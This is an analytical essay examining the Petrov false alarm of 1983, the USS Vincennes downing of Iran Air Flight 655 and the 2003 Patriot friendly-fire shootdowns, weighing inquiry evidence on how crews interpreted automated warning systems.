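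If Petrov called headquarters in the first few minutes, as he probably did, radar could not yet have detected the five missiles on his screen, so the lack of radar detections was not evidence for or against them. But the Soviet radar network of 1983 covered the North Atlantic and would have detected missiles launched from there sooner. The lack of detections was therefore some evidence against the larger submarine attack that Oko could not detect, though only from the directions the radars covered.

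The Soviet Union had tried to build over-the-horizon radars that could detect launches in the United States almost at once and so check a satellite warning within minutes. These radars bounce their signals off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. They never worked as well as planned, and Podvig writes that they played no significant part in the warning system.

Podvig's later summary of Petrov's reasons, which draws on the journalist David Hoffman's interview with Petrov, does not mention radar. Petrov may have considered the lack of radar detections at the time and misjudged its significance. He may also have learned during the wait that the radars were still detecting nothing, and remembered this years later as one of his reasons for the call. By the end of the 23 minutes, the lack of detections had become very good evidence of a false alarm.

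### Whether he prevented a nuclear war

Physics Today states flatly that Petrov's thinking "averted nuclear war". The BBC article says that Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and that retaliation was almost certain in the political climate of 1983. On this view, if Petrov had confirmed the attack, Soviet leaders would have had a few minutes to decide and would have fired their missiles before the American ones were due to arrive.

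Podvig disagrees, mainly because of how the Soviet Union planned to use its nuclear forces. After a high-level commission studied the options in the late 1960s, the Soviet Union chose to put its missiles in hardened silos, absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, rather than launch on a warning alone. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most of the silos, and Soviet radars could not provide enough time to launch on warning.

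Several steps lay between a warning at Serpukhov-15, Petrov's centre, and a launch, and Podvig told Korducki that "nobody would've pressed the button." The centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the headquarters of the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. The duty officer there would have called the country's leaders into a conference, which probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they took the warning seriously, they could issue what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to fire.

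The alarm of January 1978 and the timing of the radars both support him. The 1978 alarm also reached the General Staff, and it lasted until the supposed missiles were minutes away, yet nobody began the procedure for retaliation. In 1983, real missiles would have started to appear on radar while the leaders were still conferring, and the radars would have detected none.

Podvig's conclusion calls for caution because he relies on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, and he describes the Soviet record as fragmentary, with almost no documents on accidents. In 2000 he and his co-authors wrote that it was unclear what arrangements for launch authority were in place that night, so his present confidence rests on how he has since reconstructed the procedure. The system could technically have supported a launch on warning, even if nobody planned one. A preliminary command would also have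 carried risk, because it would have authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership. American intelligence might also have noticed Soviet preparations and responded, the reverse of what Borning feared during the American alarms.

The claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war goes well beyond the evidence. If he had confirmed the attack, war would have followed only if several headquarters had missed the error and the leaders had ignored the lack of radar detections and abandoned their plan to wait for explosions. It is more defensible to say that he helped his superiors dismiss the alarm sooner and made a dangerous preparatory step less likely. Podvig still thinks it took "courage and guts" to contradict a computerised system of which the Soviet military was very proud.

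### Memories of the night

The incident stayed secret for about a decade. Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the missile-defence forces, disclosed it in the early 1990s, and most of the details come from interviews Petrov gave in 1999, 2004, 2006 and 2013. There is no good record from the night to check them against. Petrov had not written down events as they happened, and investigators pressed him hard about this. He told the BBC that the military reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook, not for his decision.

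Petrov's account of how the military treated him is mostly consistent. Votintsev praised him at first, but an investigation followed, and Petrov received no official reward. He believed that the investigators wanted to blame him for the failure of equipment that the military had rushed into service. In 2004 he said that if he had been rewarded, somebody else would have had to "take the rap" for the faults. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* also states that he was denied promotions and reassigned before he retired early. He died in May 2017, aged 77.

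Votintsev confirmed that the alarm took place, and the commission's reported finding explains its cause, but Petrov's reasons, their order and how sure he felt depend almost entirely on his own memory. His descriptions vary in emphasis. In 1999 he spoke of a "funny feeling in my gut" and of the small number of missiles. In 2013 he stressed the strength of the alert and put the odds that it was real at 50-50. He could easily have had all these thoughts within a few minutes, but after 16 or 30 years and many retellings, nobody could reliably say which of them had determined his decision.

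Petrov's remark that the Soviet Union was "lucky it was me" deserves the most doubt. He believed that his colleagues, as professional soldiers trained to obey, would have reported an attack. But in the mid-1970s, a malfunction automatically sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces, and the officers at all but one, also professional soldiers, recognised the mistake and did not follow the order. Their situation was less frightening than Petrov's, since nobody had told them that missiles were on the way, but their behaviour suggests that his colleagues might not have simply obeyed the equipment. Petrov was otherwise more modest, saying that foreigners exaggerated his heroism.

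### A justified override, with some luck

Petrov had enough evidence to conclude that the alarm was probably false. A massive attack would have shown more missiles, his operators could not see any, and he knew that the software was unreliable. None of these facts would have been enough alone, and even together they could not rule out a small strike or an accidental launch, so he was partly lucky to be right. He was also lucky that the satellite's picture was accurate.

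The consequences of each possible mistake also supported Petrov's decision. Wrongly confirming an attack would have pushed frightened leaders towards preparing a launch. Wrongly dismissing one would have lost them some minutes of warning, but they already had the computers' alarm, the radars would soon have detected the missiles, and Soviet forces were designed to retaliate after an attack. An officer in his position therefore needed to be much more than half sure before confirming an attack, so Petrov was right not to confirm this one even if he really thought the odds were 50-50.

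Accounts differ on what Petrov told headquarters. In Podvig's account, he reported that he judged the alarm to be false, which let his superiors know that this was one officer's judgement and left them free to keep checking. According to the BBC, he reported a system malfunction. If he did, he went beyond his evidence, because his crew had looked for a malfunction and had not found one.

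## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's radar correctly tracked the aircraft climbing at an airliner's speed, but the crew told their captain that an Iranian fighter was diving towards them. In the false alarms of 1979 to 1983, by contrast, machines had indicated missiles that did not exist, and people had doubted the warnings.

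Most of the evidence comes from an inquiry by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His report appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), along with reviews by General George Crist, the head of Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty had the magnetic tapes from the ship's computers, which recorded the radar data and most operators' button presses to the second. The tapes did not record what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles, so he relied on testimony for that.

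### What Aegis displayed

Vincennes carried Aegis, the Navy's most advanced air-defence system, which links a long-range radar to computers and missiles. It could follow several hundred objects at once and share their tracks with other ships over a data network called Link 11. In the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fought the ship, four screens about a metre square showed each track as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. The screens could not show a track's current altitude, so an operator had to select the track and read the altitude from a smaller display at a console.

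Aegis could measure an aircraft's position and speed but could not identify its type. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so, and the radar operators could not even judge an aircraft's size. One automatic rule on the ship would have labelled a track an assumed enemy, but only at 1,150 knots or more, about three times the speed of a climbing airliner. People had to identify slower aircraft, and standing orders required them to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", including scheduled flights. Crist ordered this guidance corrected after the shootdown.

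### Why the crew expected an attack

Iran and Iraq had been at war since 1980, and both attacked merchant ships in the Gulf. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired on the American frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. American commanders then received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The task force's local orders were blunter: "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

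The crew also had more recent reasons for suspicion. In April 1988, during a naval battle in the same waters, eleven Iranian F-4 fighters had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military aircraft. In late June, Iran moved at least one F-14, a fighter the United States had supplied before the Iranian revolution, to the same airfield. The task force warned its ships about this, and intelligence reports predicted trouble around the 4 July weekend. But an F-14 was unlikely to attack a ship. According to *The Fog of War*, a Navy history of the incident (Cox, 2018), Iran's F-14s had arrived without the means to do so. Analysts thought Iran might have added missiles for the purpose, but had no intelligence that it had done so.

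On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats were threatening merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz. Vincennes's helicopter went to watch them and reported that one had fired at it. By Cox's account, the boat fired ten rounds ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning. The ship's captain, Will Rogers, had already left his assigned station for the strait once that morning, and a superior had countermanded the move. He now headed back at full speed and crossed into Iranian waters. He asked the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for permission to attack the boats, and Less agreed without knowing where the ship was. Vincennes opened fire at 10:13 Iranian time, and Flight 655 took off four minutes later.

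The crew's experience was a poor guide to how common enemy aircraft were. Over the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the area each week. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, compared with about one F-14 patrol a day over the previous week, so an aircraft leaving there was more likely to be an airliner than an F-14. But the gunfight made this an unusual morning, and on three of the previous four days an F-14 patrol had begun at about 10:30.

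### Seven minutes

The ship's radar detected Flight 655 at 10:17, over the runway and 47 nautical miles from the ship. The plane's transponder answered the ship's IFF query with code 6760 in Mode III, an identity mode that both airliners and military aircraft ordinarily use. An operator labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy", as the standing orders required. The petty officer responsible for identification looked for the flight in a commercial timetable but missed it. The flight had left 27 minutes late, and Cox also blames the dark room and confusion over time zones.

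The ship sent its first radio warning at 10:19, when the aircraft was 40 miles away. A minute later the identification operator announced a second transponder reply, code 1100 in Mode II, a military mode. The Navy had associated that code with Iranian F-14s. Several people thought they had also heard an F-14 warning from the ship's signals-intelligence room, but the operator there denied giving one. Another sailor added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens. In the same minute a shell jammed in the forward gun. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim its other gun at the boats, and books and equipment fell from the desks.

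At 10:21, with the aircraft 28 miles away, the crew of Vincennes told Less that an Iranian F-14 was approaching and that they intended to fire at 20 miles. Less agreed but told them to warn the aircraft first. One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. When the aircraft was 20 miles away, he held his fire because the crew had detected no radar signals confirming that it was a fighter.

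Shortly after 10:23:45, when the aircraft was just inside 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, began reporting over an internal voice circuit that it was descending. He repeated this whenever he found a gap in the conversation, and by the end he was yelling. The air-warfare adviser passed the report on to Rogers as fact. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. The first missile hit Flight 655 eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

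Flight 655 had never answered the warnings. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency and three on the international one. The task force had briefed arriving ships that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency. A 1987 American notice had told pilots to monitor the distress frequencies, but Flight 655's pilot was climbing and talking to air traffic control, and Fogarty thought he probably was not listening. If he was listening, he would have heard warnings addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft on a certain course and speed. None of the warnings from Vincennes that Fogarty quotes included the plane's transponder code, which would have made it clearer to the pilot that they were meant for him.

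### What the tapes recorded

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or remembered by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| **Altitude** | Rising throughout, from 900 to 13,500 feet | Falling as the aircraft closed in, to about 7,800 feet |
| **Speed at the end** | About 385 knots | About 450 knots |
| **Transponder** | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| **Position** | 3.4 miles from the centre of a corridor 20 miles wide | Turning off its route to attack |

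Until about 10:22 some of the crew had the right altitudes and were reading them aloud. Successive radio warnings gave 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, the last less than two minutes before the coordinator began reporting a descent. Aegis was also sending the correct altitude to other ships, and it transmitted 12,500 feet seconds after Rogers turned the key.

Some of the wrong figures may have entered people's memories afterwards. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Flight 655 passed through about half a minute after the missiles hit, as it fell towards the sea. The internal voice circuit is not on the list of channels the ship was recording, so only testimony can establish who reported a descent and when. Rogers, his adviser and the coordinator all remembered hearing such reports before the launch, so at least some were probably made in time to affect the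 decision.

The public also heard the crew's version first. Crowe initially announced that the aircraft was outside its corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### The military transponder code

The identification operator read the Mode II code from a separate IFF display, not from the track that Aegis had compiled. When he selected Flight 655 as it took off, the IFF equipment was set to check for replies from the aircraft's distance at that moment. This setting, called a range gate, did not move with the aircraft. He left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still checking for replies from around the airfield as Flight 655 flew towards the ship.

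A military aircraft on the ground there could have answered. Atmospheric conditions that day were trapping radio signals near the surface, an effect called ducting, which let them travel much further than usual. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had replied. He also thought the operator might have confused Mode II code 1100 with Mode I code 11, which an Iranian C-130 transport was sending when it took off at about the time of the launch. The C-130 took off several minutes after the F-14 announcement, so this confusion would explain what people remembered later better than it explains the announcement.

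Aegis itself never attached a Mode II reply to Flight 655. After the F-14 announcement, the tactical information coordinator queried the aircraft again and received only a Mode III reply. This was some evidence against a fighter, but it did not rule one out, because American forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every mode. The aircraft remained labeled an F-14, and the same coordinator soon reported that it was descending.

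Crowe argued that the mistaken code was not critical because, without it, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it in the same way. This is hard to accept, because the rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship fired on an aircraft, unless the aircraft attacked or showed hostile intent. Less approved the attack partly because Vincennes had reported that the aircraft was an F-14. The label also led the crew to expect a specific threat, which made it easier for them to misinterpret what came next.

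### Two aircraft numbered 4474

Rogers had another explanation for the reported descent. *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, describes it based on interviews with him. Vincennes first assigned Flight 655 track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it over Link 11 as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports and adopted the Sides number without alerting anyone to the change.

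Track number 4474 was then free for reuse. In the Gulf of Oman, the destroyer USS Spruance assigned it to an American A-6 attack jet, and the British warship HMS Manchester passed that track to Vincennes when it joined the data network. Rogers then asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the aircraft on the screen. By Rogers's account, the answer was that it was descending from 12,000 feet at about 450 knots, which was true of the A-6.

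The evidence supports only part of this account, which Cox presents as settled fact. The tapes confirm that track number 4474 was briefly assigned to an aircraft about 110 miles away and that an operator selected it for five seconds at 10:22. That aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that crew members later attributed to Flight 655. Fogarty concluded that no tracks had been mixed up on Link 11, on the grounds that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131. That finding does not rule out Rogers's explanation, which concerns 4474.

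The timing is a bigger problem for Rogers's explanation. Track 4474 disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator looked at it, so it was gone by about 10:23:45. Fogarty thought the reports reaching Rogers were correct until then, and that the false ones continued until the missiles launched. A few witnesses remembered an earlier report of a descent, at around 20 miles, which would fit the A-6. Rogers's explanation could therefore account for an early false report, and perhaps for why people expected a descent, but not for new readings of a falling altitude in the last 20 seconds.

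Dotterway tried to settle the matter by plotting 18 altitudes that crew members remembered. Most of the altitudes for times up to 10:22 were within 2,000 feet of the recorded altitude, and most of the later ones were about 3,000 to 7,000 feet too low. She drew a rising line through the accurate memories and a falling line through the inaccurate ones, and concluded that the crew had been looking at data from two aircraft. But sorting the memories by accuracy first makes it easy to find two such lines, whatever the cause. Many of the late memories also cluster between 7,000 and 8,000 feet. The A-6 is never at that height in the published data, but Flight 655 fell through it after the missiles hit.

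### What USS Sides knew

Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes, and its crew were watching the same aircraft. Two of Sides's operators remembered identifying the aircraft as a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for the regular Iranian passenger service, and reporting this to the officer directing the ship's tactics, who did not remember hearing the report. Another sailor described growing excitement and yelling about a commercial aircraft.

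Cox says that Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, also concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had aimed his missile radar at it, and it did not react, though a fighter probably would have. It was climbing steadily and sending out no signals typical of an F-14. Carlson did not tell Vincennes what he thought because he assumed that Aegis was giving Rogers a better picture than his own.

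The U.S. Department of Defense report records a more limited judgement, that the aircraft was a "non-threat". Carlson based this partly on how far from Sides it would pass, which was little guide to the danger to Vincennes, and then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol aircraft. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* describes him working out what had happened as the wreckage came down. He may therefore have been less certain at the time than Cox suggests.

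Even a tentative message from the frigate Sides would have been valuable, because the ship had its own radar and its crew were not in a gunfight. A report that the aircraft was still climbing would have given Rogers a reason to question what he was hearing.

Carlson deferred to Aegis without seeing what it displayed, and Less did something similar. Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among Less's reasons for approving the attack, but Less had no usable live data from the ship and could not check whether the crew were correctly reporting what Aegis displayed.

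### What the captain's evidence was worth

Fogarty listed sixteen considerations behind Rogers's decision. Several were about as likely with an airliner as with an attacker, so they did little to distinguish between the two. Airliners and military aircraft both used Bandar Abbas. Flight 655 was heading straight for Vincennes, but the ship was only a mile from the centre line of the air route to Dubai. The aircraft was lower than most airliners because it had just taken off. It did not answer the warnings, but the pilot may not have heard them. The lack of radar signals from the aircraft was, if anything, slight evidence against a fighter, although an F-14 could attack with its radar off.

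The intelligence warnings, the April battle and the gunfight raised the odds of an attack and gave Rogers good reason to take an unidentified aircraft seriously. But they would have applied to any aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas that morning, so they could not help him tell an airliner from a fighter.

The strongest evidence that the aircraft was a fighter was the Mode II code and the reported dive, and both were false. Three others supported the coordinator's belief that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached that conclusion independently. If they had heard it from the coordinator, their agreement gave Rogers no additional evidence of a dive.

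Crowe and Crist disagreed about how much the reported descent mattered. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since it came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and left many other uncertainties. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Rogers's behaviour partly supports Crist, because he already had permission to fire at 20 miles but chose to wait. By 10 miles, however, he was running out of time to use his missiles effectively, so he might have fired even without the report.

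### Stress, displays and command

Fogarty never established why the coordinator reported a falling altitude when his console displayed a rising one. He consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment". On this theory, the coordinator was so convinced an F-14 was attacking that he unconsciously distorted the data to fit. That is plausible for someone under great stress, but the specialists arrived only after the formal hearings had closed, and the theory could explain almost any mistake by someone with a strong expectation.

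Fogarty also suggested a simpler cause. The coordinator was calling out the aircraft's range as it fell from 15 miles to 10, and he or his listeners may have confused range with altitude. Expectation could have contributed too, since people waiting for an attacker to dive might readily hear falling numbers as a descent.

A better display could have exposed the mistake. The consoles showed altitude as a number, so operators had to compare two readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended finding a way for the large screens to show "ascending" or "descending". Fogarty wanted the Navy to look for a way to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft. Time magazine reported suspicions in Washington that officials were blaming the crew to protect Aegis from criticism. Crowe maintained that Aegis had performed as designed, and the tapes support him. But his recommendations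 suggest that the design made errors harder to notice.

The display cannot fully explain the shootdown, because Rogers's air-warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console. Crist criticised him for not looking at it. The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the operators before and considered them reliable.

Rogers had also moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, where the officer had to advise him while handling radio reports to the task force. A less experienced officer took over coordinating the ship's air defences and repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to authorise the missiles. Crist thought the change of officers had removed a second check on the operators' reports. So many people were using the internal voice circuit that information was hard to get across.

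The crew's training had not prepared them well to tell airliners from attackers. Vincennes had deployed at short notice and missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf normally completed. In an exercise in the Philippines in May, the crew had to pick out attacking aircraft from normal air traffic but relied mainly on encrypted IFF, which neither an airliner nor an Iranian fighter would answer.

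Carlson blamed the way Rogers ran his ship. In a 1989 article, which the Los Angeles Times reported in *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he said that Vincennes was nicknamed "Robo Cruiser" and that restraint was "not her long suit". He had observed the ship for a month, though he also had to explain his own silence. Cox agrees that Rogers was unusually aggressive, and describes film from that day of the crew cheering and shouting.

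Rogers's aggressiveness helps explain why Vincennes was fighting gunboats under an air route, which left him little attention for the aircraft. But it does not explain the false reports, and he held his fire at 20 miles. The failure to check the altitude is a better-supported explanation for the final error than Rogers's temperament or the coordinator's state of mind. The correct figure was available, and the adviser said he had relied on people.

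Fogarty found no negligence and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. The Pentagon disciplined nobody, and Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew one officer's letter of censure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. The control tower did fail to warn the flight, but Crowe's argument looks weaker because Vincennes had pursued the boats into Iranian waters, a fact the Pentagon initially withheld from the public report.

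### Did the crew follow the computer or reject it?

The tapes show that Aegis had the aircraft's altitude, speed and position right, and Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. The disaster is still commonly read as a case of too much trust in technology. Peace Magazine's *The Instructive Tragedy of the Airbus*, for example, warned against relying on sophisticated hardware such as Aegis. The tapes contradict this reading if it means that the crew followed a computer's mistake.

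The operator's reading of the Mode II code is the part of the incident closest to automation bias, because he trusted what an electronic display appeared to show. The signal on the display was probably real and came from a military aircraft, but he wrongly attributed it to Flight 655. The fixed range gate made that mistake easy to make.

Kahn and colleagues claim the opposite, that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected this output. They use the case to show that algorithm aversion can be as harmful as automation bias. An EBSCO account likewise claims that the IFF "reported the target as a commercial airliner".

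Fogarty's evidence does not support either statement. The crew identified the track as "unknown assumed enemy" and then as "F-14", and there is no record of Aegis identifying it as an airliner. An F-14 or an airliner could have sent the Mode III reply. Crowe went too far in the other direction when he wrote that the sensors had given no clear indication that the aircraft was not an F-14. Its steady climb along an air route was evidence of an airliner, though a person had to interpret it.

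Aegis had better information than the crew acted on, as Kahn and colleagues say. But for this to be algorithm aversion, Rogers or his adviser would have to have rejected that information, and there is no sign that either did. Rogers did not usually read altitudes from his own console, and his adviser accepted the coordinator's report without checking it. Both seem to have believed that the operators were reporting what Aegis displayed.

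The crew needed someone to compare the spoken reports with the Aegis display before Rogers fired. Telling them to trust Aegis more would have done little good. Crowe recommended that one of the two senior air-warfare officers confirm important reports, such as a descent, especially when they came just as the captain was about to fire.

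## The Patriot shootdowns of coalition aircraft, 2003

The Vincennes crew acted on mistaken spoken reports even though their display was correct. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the displays of the US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system misled their crews by showing coalition aircraft as incoming enemy missiles. Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado bomber in March and a US Navy F/A-18 fighter on 2 April, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

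### How Patriot classified a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where two soldiers watch the screens. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. In Iraq, the batteries' task was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, they had no assigned role against aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The main danger to a friendly aircraft was therefore that the computer would classify it as a missile, because the crew would then follow the rules for missiles.

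MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) describes how the Patriot's computer calculated each object's altitude, speed and trajectory. It used these to distinguish aircraft from missiles, and one type of missile from another, and displayed the result as an icon. It also calculated where each missile would land.

An anti-radiation missile flies down towards the radar it is attacking, and so does an aircraft landing at an airfield near the radar. The Tornado resembled a missile even more closely because it was making a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives steeply towards the runway (McCarthy, 2013, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*). An IFF reply would have prevented the computer from classifying it as a missile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could meet every criterion for that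 classification.

The criteria were also very broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles available around the world, not just those Iraq might have. Each extra type of missile widened the range of flight paths that counted as an attack, so an aircraft was more likely to match one. McCarthy notes that the crew could have narrowed the criteria by hand, but their battalion headquarters had not told them to.

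Patriot's mistaking an aircraft for a ballistic missile is harder to explain, because a ballistic missile flies much faster and follows an arc. The leading explanation is interference between radars. A radar measures distance by timing the echo of its own pulse. If it picks up a pulse from a neighbouring radar, the timing is wrong, and the computer may place an object where there is none. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, writes that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory. These trajectories became known as "ghost tracks".

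### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, two Tornados were returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot of the second had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft, killing him and his navigator instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry into the loss.

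The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading directly towards them. They received no reply to an IFF query. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. Scharre (2016) writes in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in a mode that required human approval for each shot and the operator accepted the computer's identification.

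Patriot had already used the lack of an IFF reply in classifying the track. The missing reply may still have looked like further support for the symbol on the screen, but anyone who treated it that way was counting the same evidence twice.

The crew had almost no other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. McCarthy thinks this was too slow to help with a one-minute decision. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

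The Patriot battery was querying aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4 but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft were using. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But it also found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply. A transponder without power cannot reply in any mode, so loading the Mode 1 codes might have made no difference.

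The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault. Ground staff had checked Mode 4 before the engines started and found it working, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times. Some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit. The crew had no reason to use the procedures for flying with a failed IFF. Patriot soldiers initially heard that the airmen were at fault, and press accounts later said the crew had not turned the IFF on. The board rejected the idea that the navigator had switched it off, deliberately or by accident.

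The board found that no single cause was to blame. Besides the IFF problems, the broad criteria and the battery's isolation, it listed:

- rules of engagement that were not strict enough to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft;
- a firing doctrine and training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system;
- air routes that did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were;
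- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, named the failed IFF, the broad criteria and the rules of engagement as factors when he reported the findings to Parliament. A working IFF would have prevented the shootdown by itself. Narrower criteria might also have prevented it if they had excluded the Tornado's descent.

Stricter rules could have helped by making the crew wait. The board thought that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A real anti-radiation missile would have kept coming towards the radar, so a few more seconds would have provided useful evidence. But waiting would have used part of the one minute in which the crew could save themselves. The rules mattered so much because soldiers who believe a missile is about to hit them are badly placed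 to decide how much of that minute to spend checking.

Judged by its result, this was automation bias, because the crew followed a wrong output. It is much less clear that their judgement was biased. They obeyed their rules of engagement, had been told to trust the system, and could see nothing that contradicted it. Ding, citing Scharre, adds that testing had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

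### The F-16

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery and fired a missile at it. Ding writes that the missile destroyed the battery, but NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that it damaged the radar and hurt nobody.

The pilot correctly believed that a radar had locked on to him but misidentified whose it was. These accounts omit what his instruments showed and how long he waited, so we cannot judge from them whether he should have known better. Ding reports that Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near Patriot batteries. A lock-on where Patriots were operating was therefore weak evidence of an Iraqi battery, but it could still be dangerous, since a Patriot had just killed two British airmen.

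### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, according to *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shootdowns. While the launchers were on standby, the system could stay in automatic mode, in which it would fire at ballistic missiles unless someone stopped it, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

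Shortly after midnight on 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad to their aircraft carrier. An E-3, a radar aircraft that monitors the airspace, was tracking them and reporting them as friendly. Patriot was also tracking them, but it listed them as unknown and did not match its tracks with the E-3's, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations.

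Patriot then displayed a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence, based on a summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front line detected what seemed to be the same missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target.

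*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what that second battery, Echo, had on its screen. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had travelled with the battalion but had left Echo by then, and he relied on unnamed sources for that night. They told him that the symbol on the screen was highly credible and unlike any false track the soldiers had seen. It indicated that several batteries were tracking a missile that had come from inside Iraq and would land on Echo's position. Intelligence briefings had predicted missile attacks with chemical warheads in that area.

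Seconds before the predicted impact, the tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so once a launcher was ready, the system fired. He either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Two interceptors hit the F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

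The Washington Post wrote that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles. The passage NBC News quoted from Central Command's summary is closer to Hawley's version. According to that passage, the centre ordered the battery "to launch status" and two interceptors then launched, in violation of the procedures for obtaining that status. CNA also writes that the system fired automatically a few seconds after the order.

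On this evidence, nobody deliberately approved the shot. Commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, and on standby it needed human permission to fire, whereas before people could only veto its shots. But the order that gave permission sounded like an order to get ready, and the second look never happened.

#### What the crews could have checked

The operators could have called up a page of data showing whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. CNA says the operator who gave the order did not look at the track data first and had not been monitoring the available information about the aircraft before Patriot misclassified it. Riggs says the interceptors had launched before anyone could check.

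The soldiers relied on one another's reports, which, according to Central Command, made the two batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that they were all detecting the same hostile missile. But if interference between Patriot radars had created the track, several units could share the error, and their agreement was very weak evidence of a real missile. The battalion needed an independent check such as the E-3, which used a different radar and had the aircraft listed as friendly.

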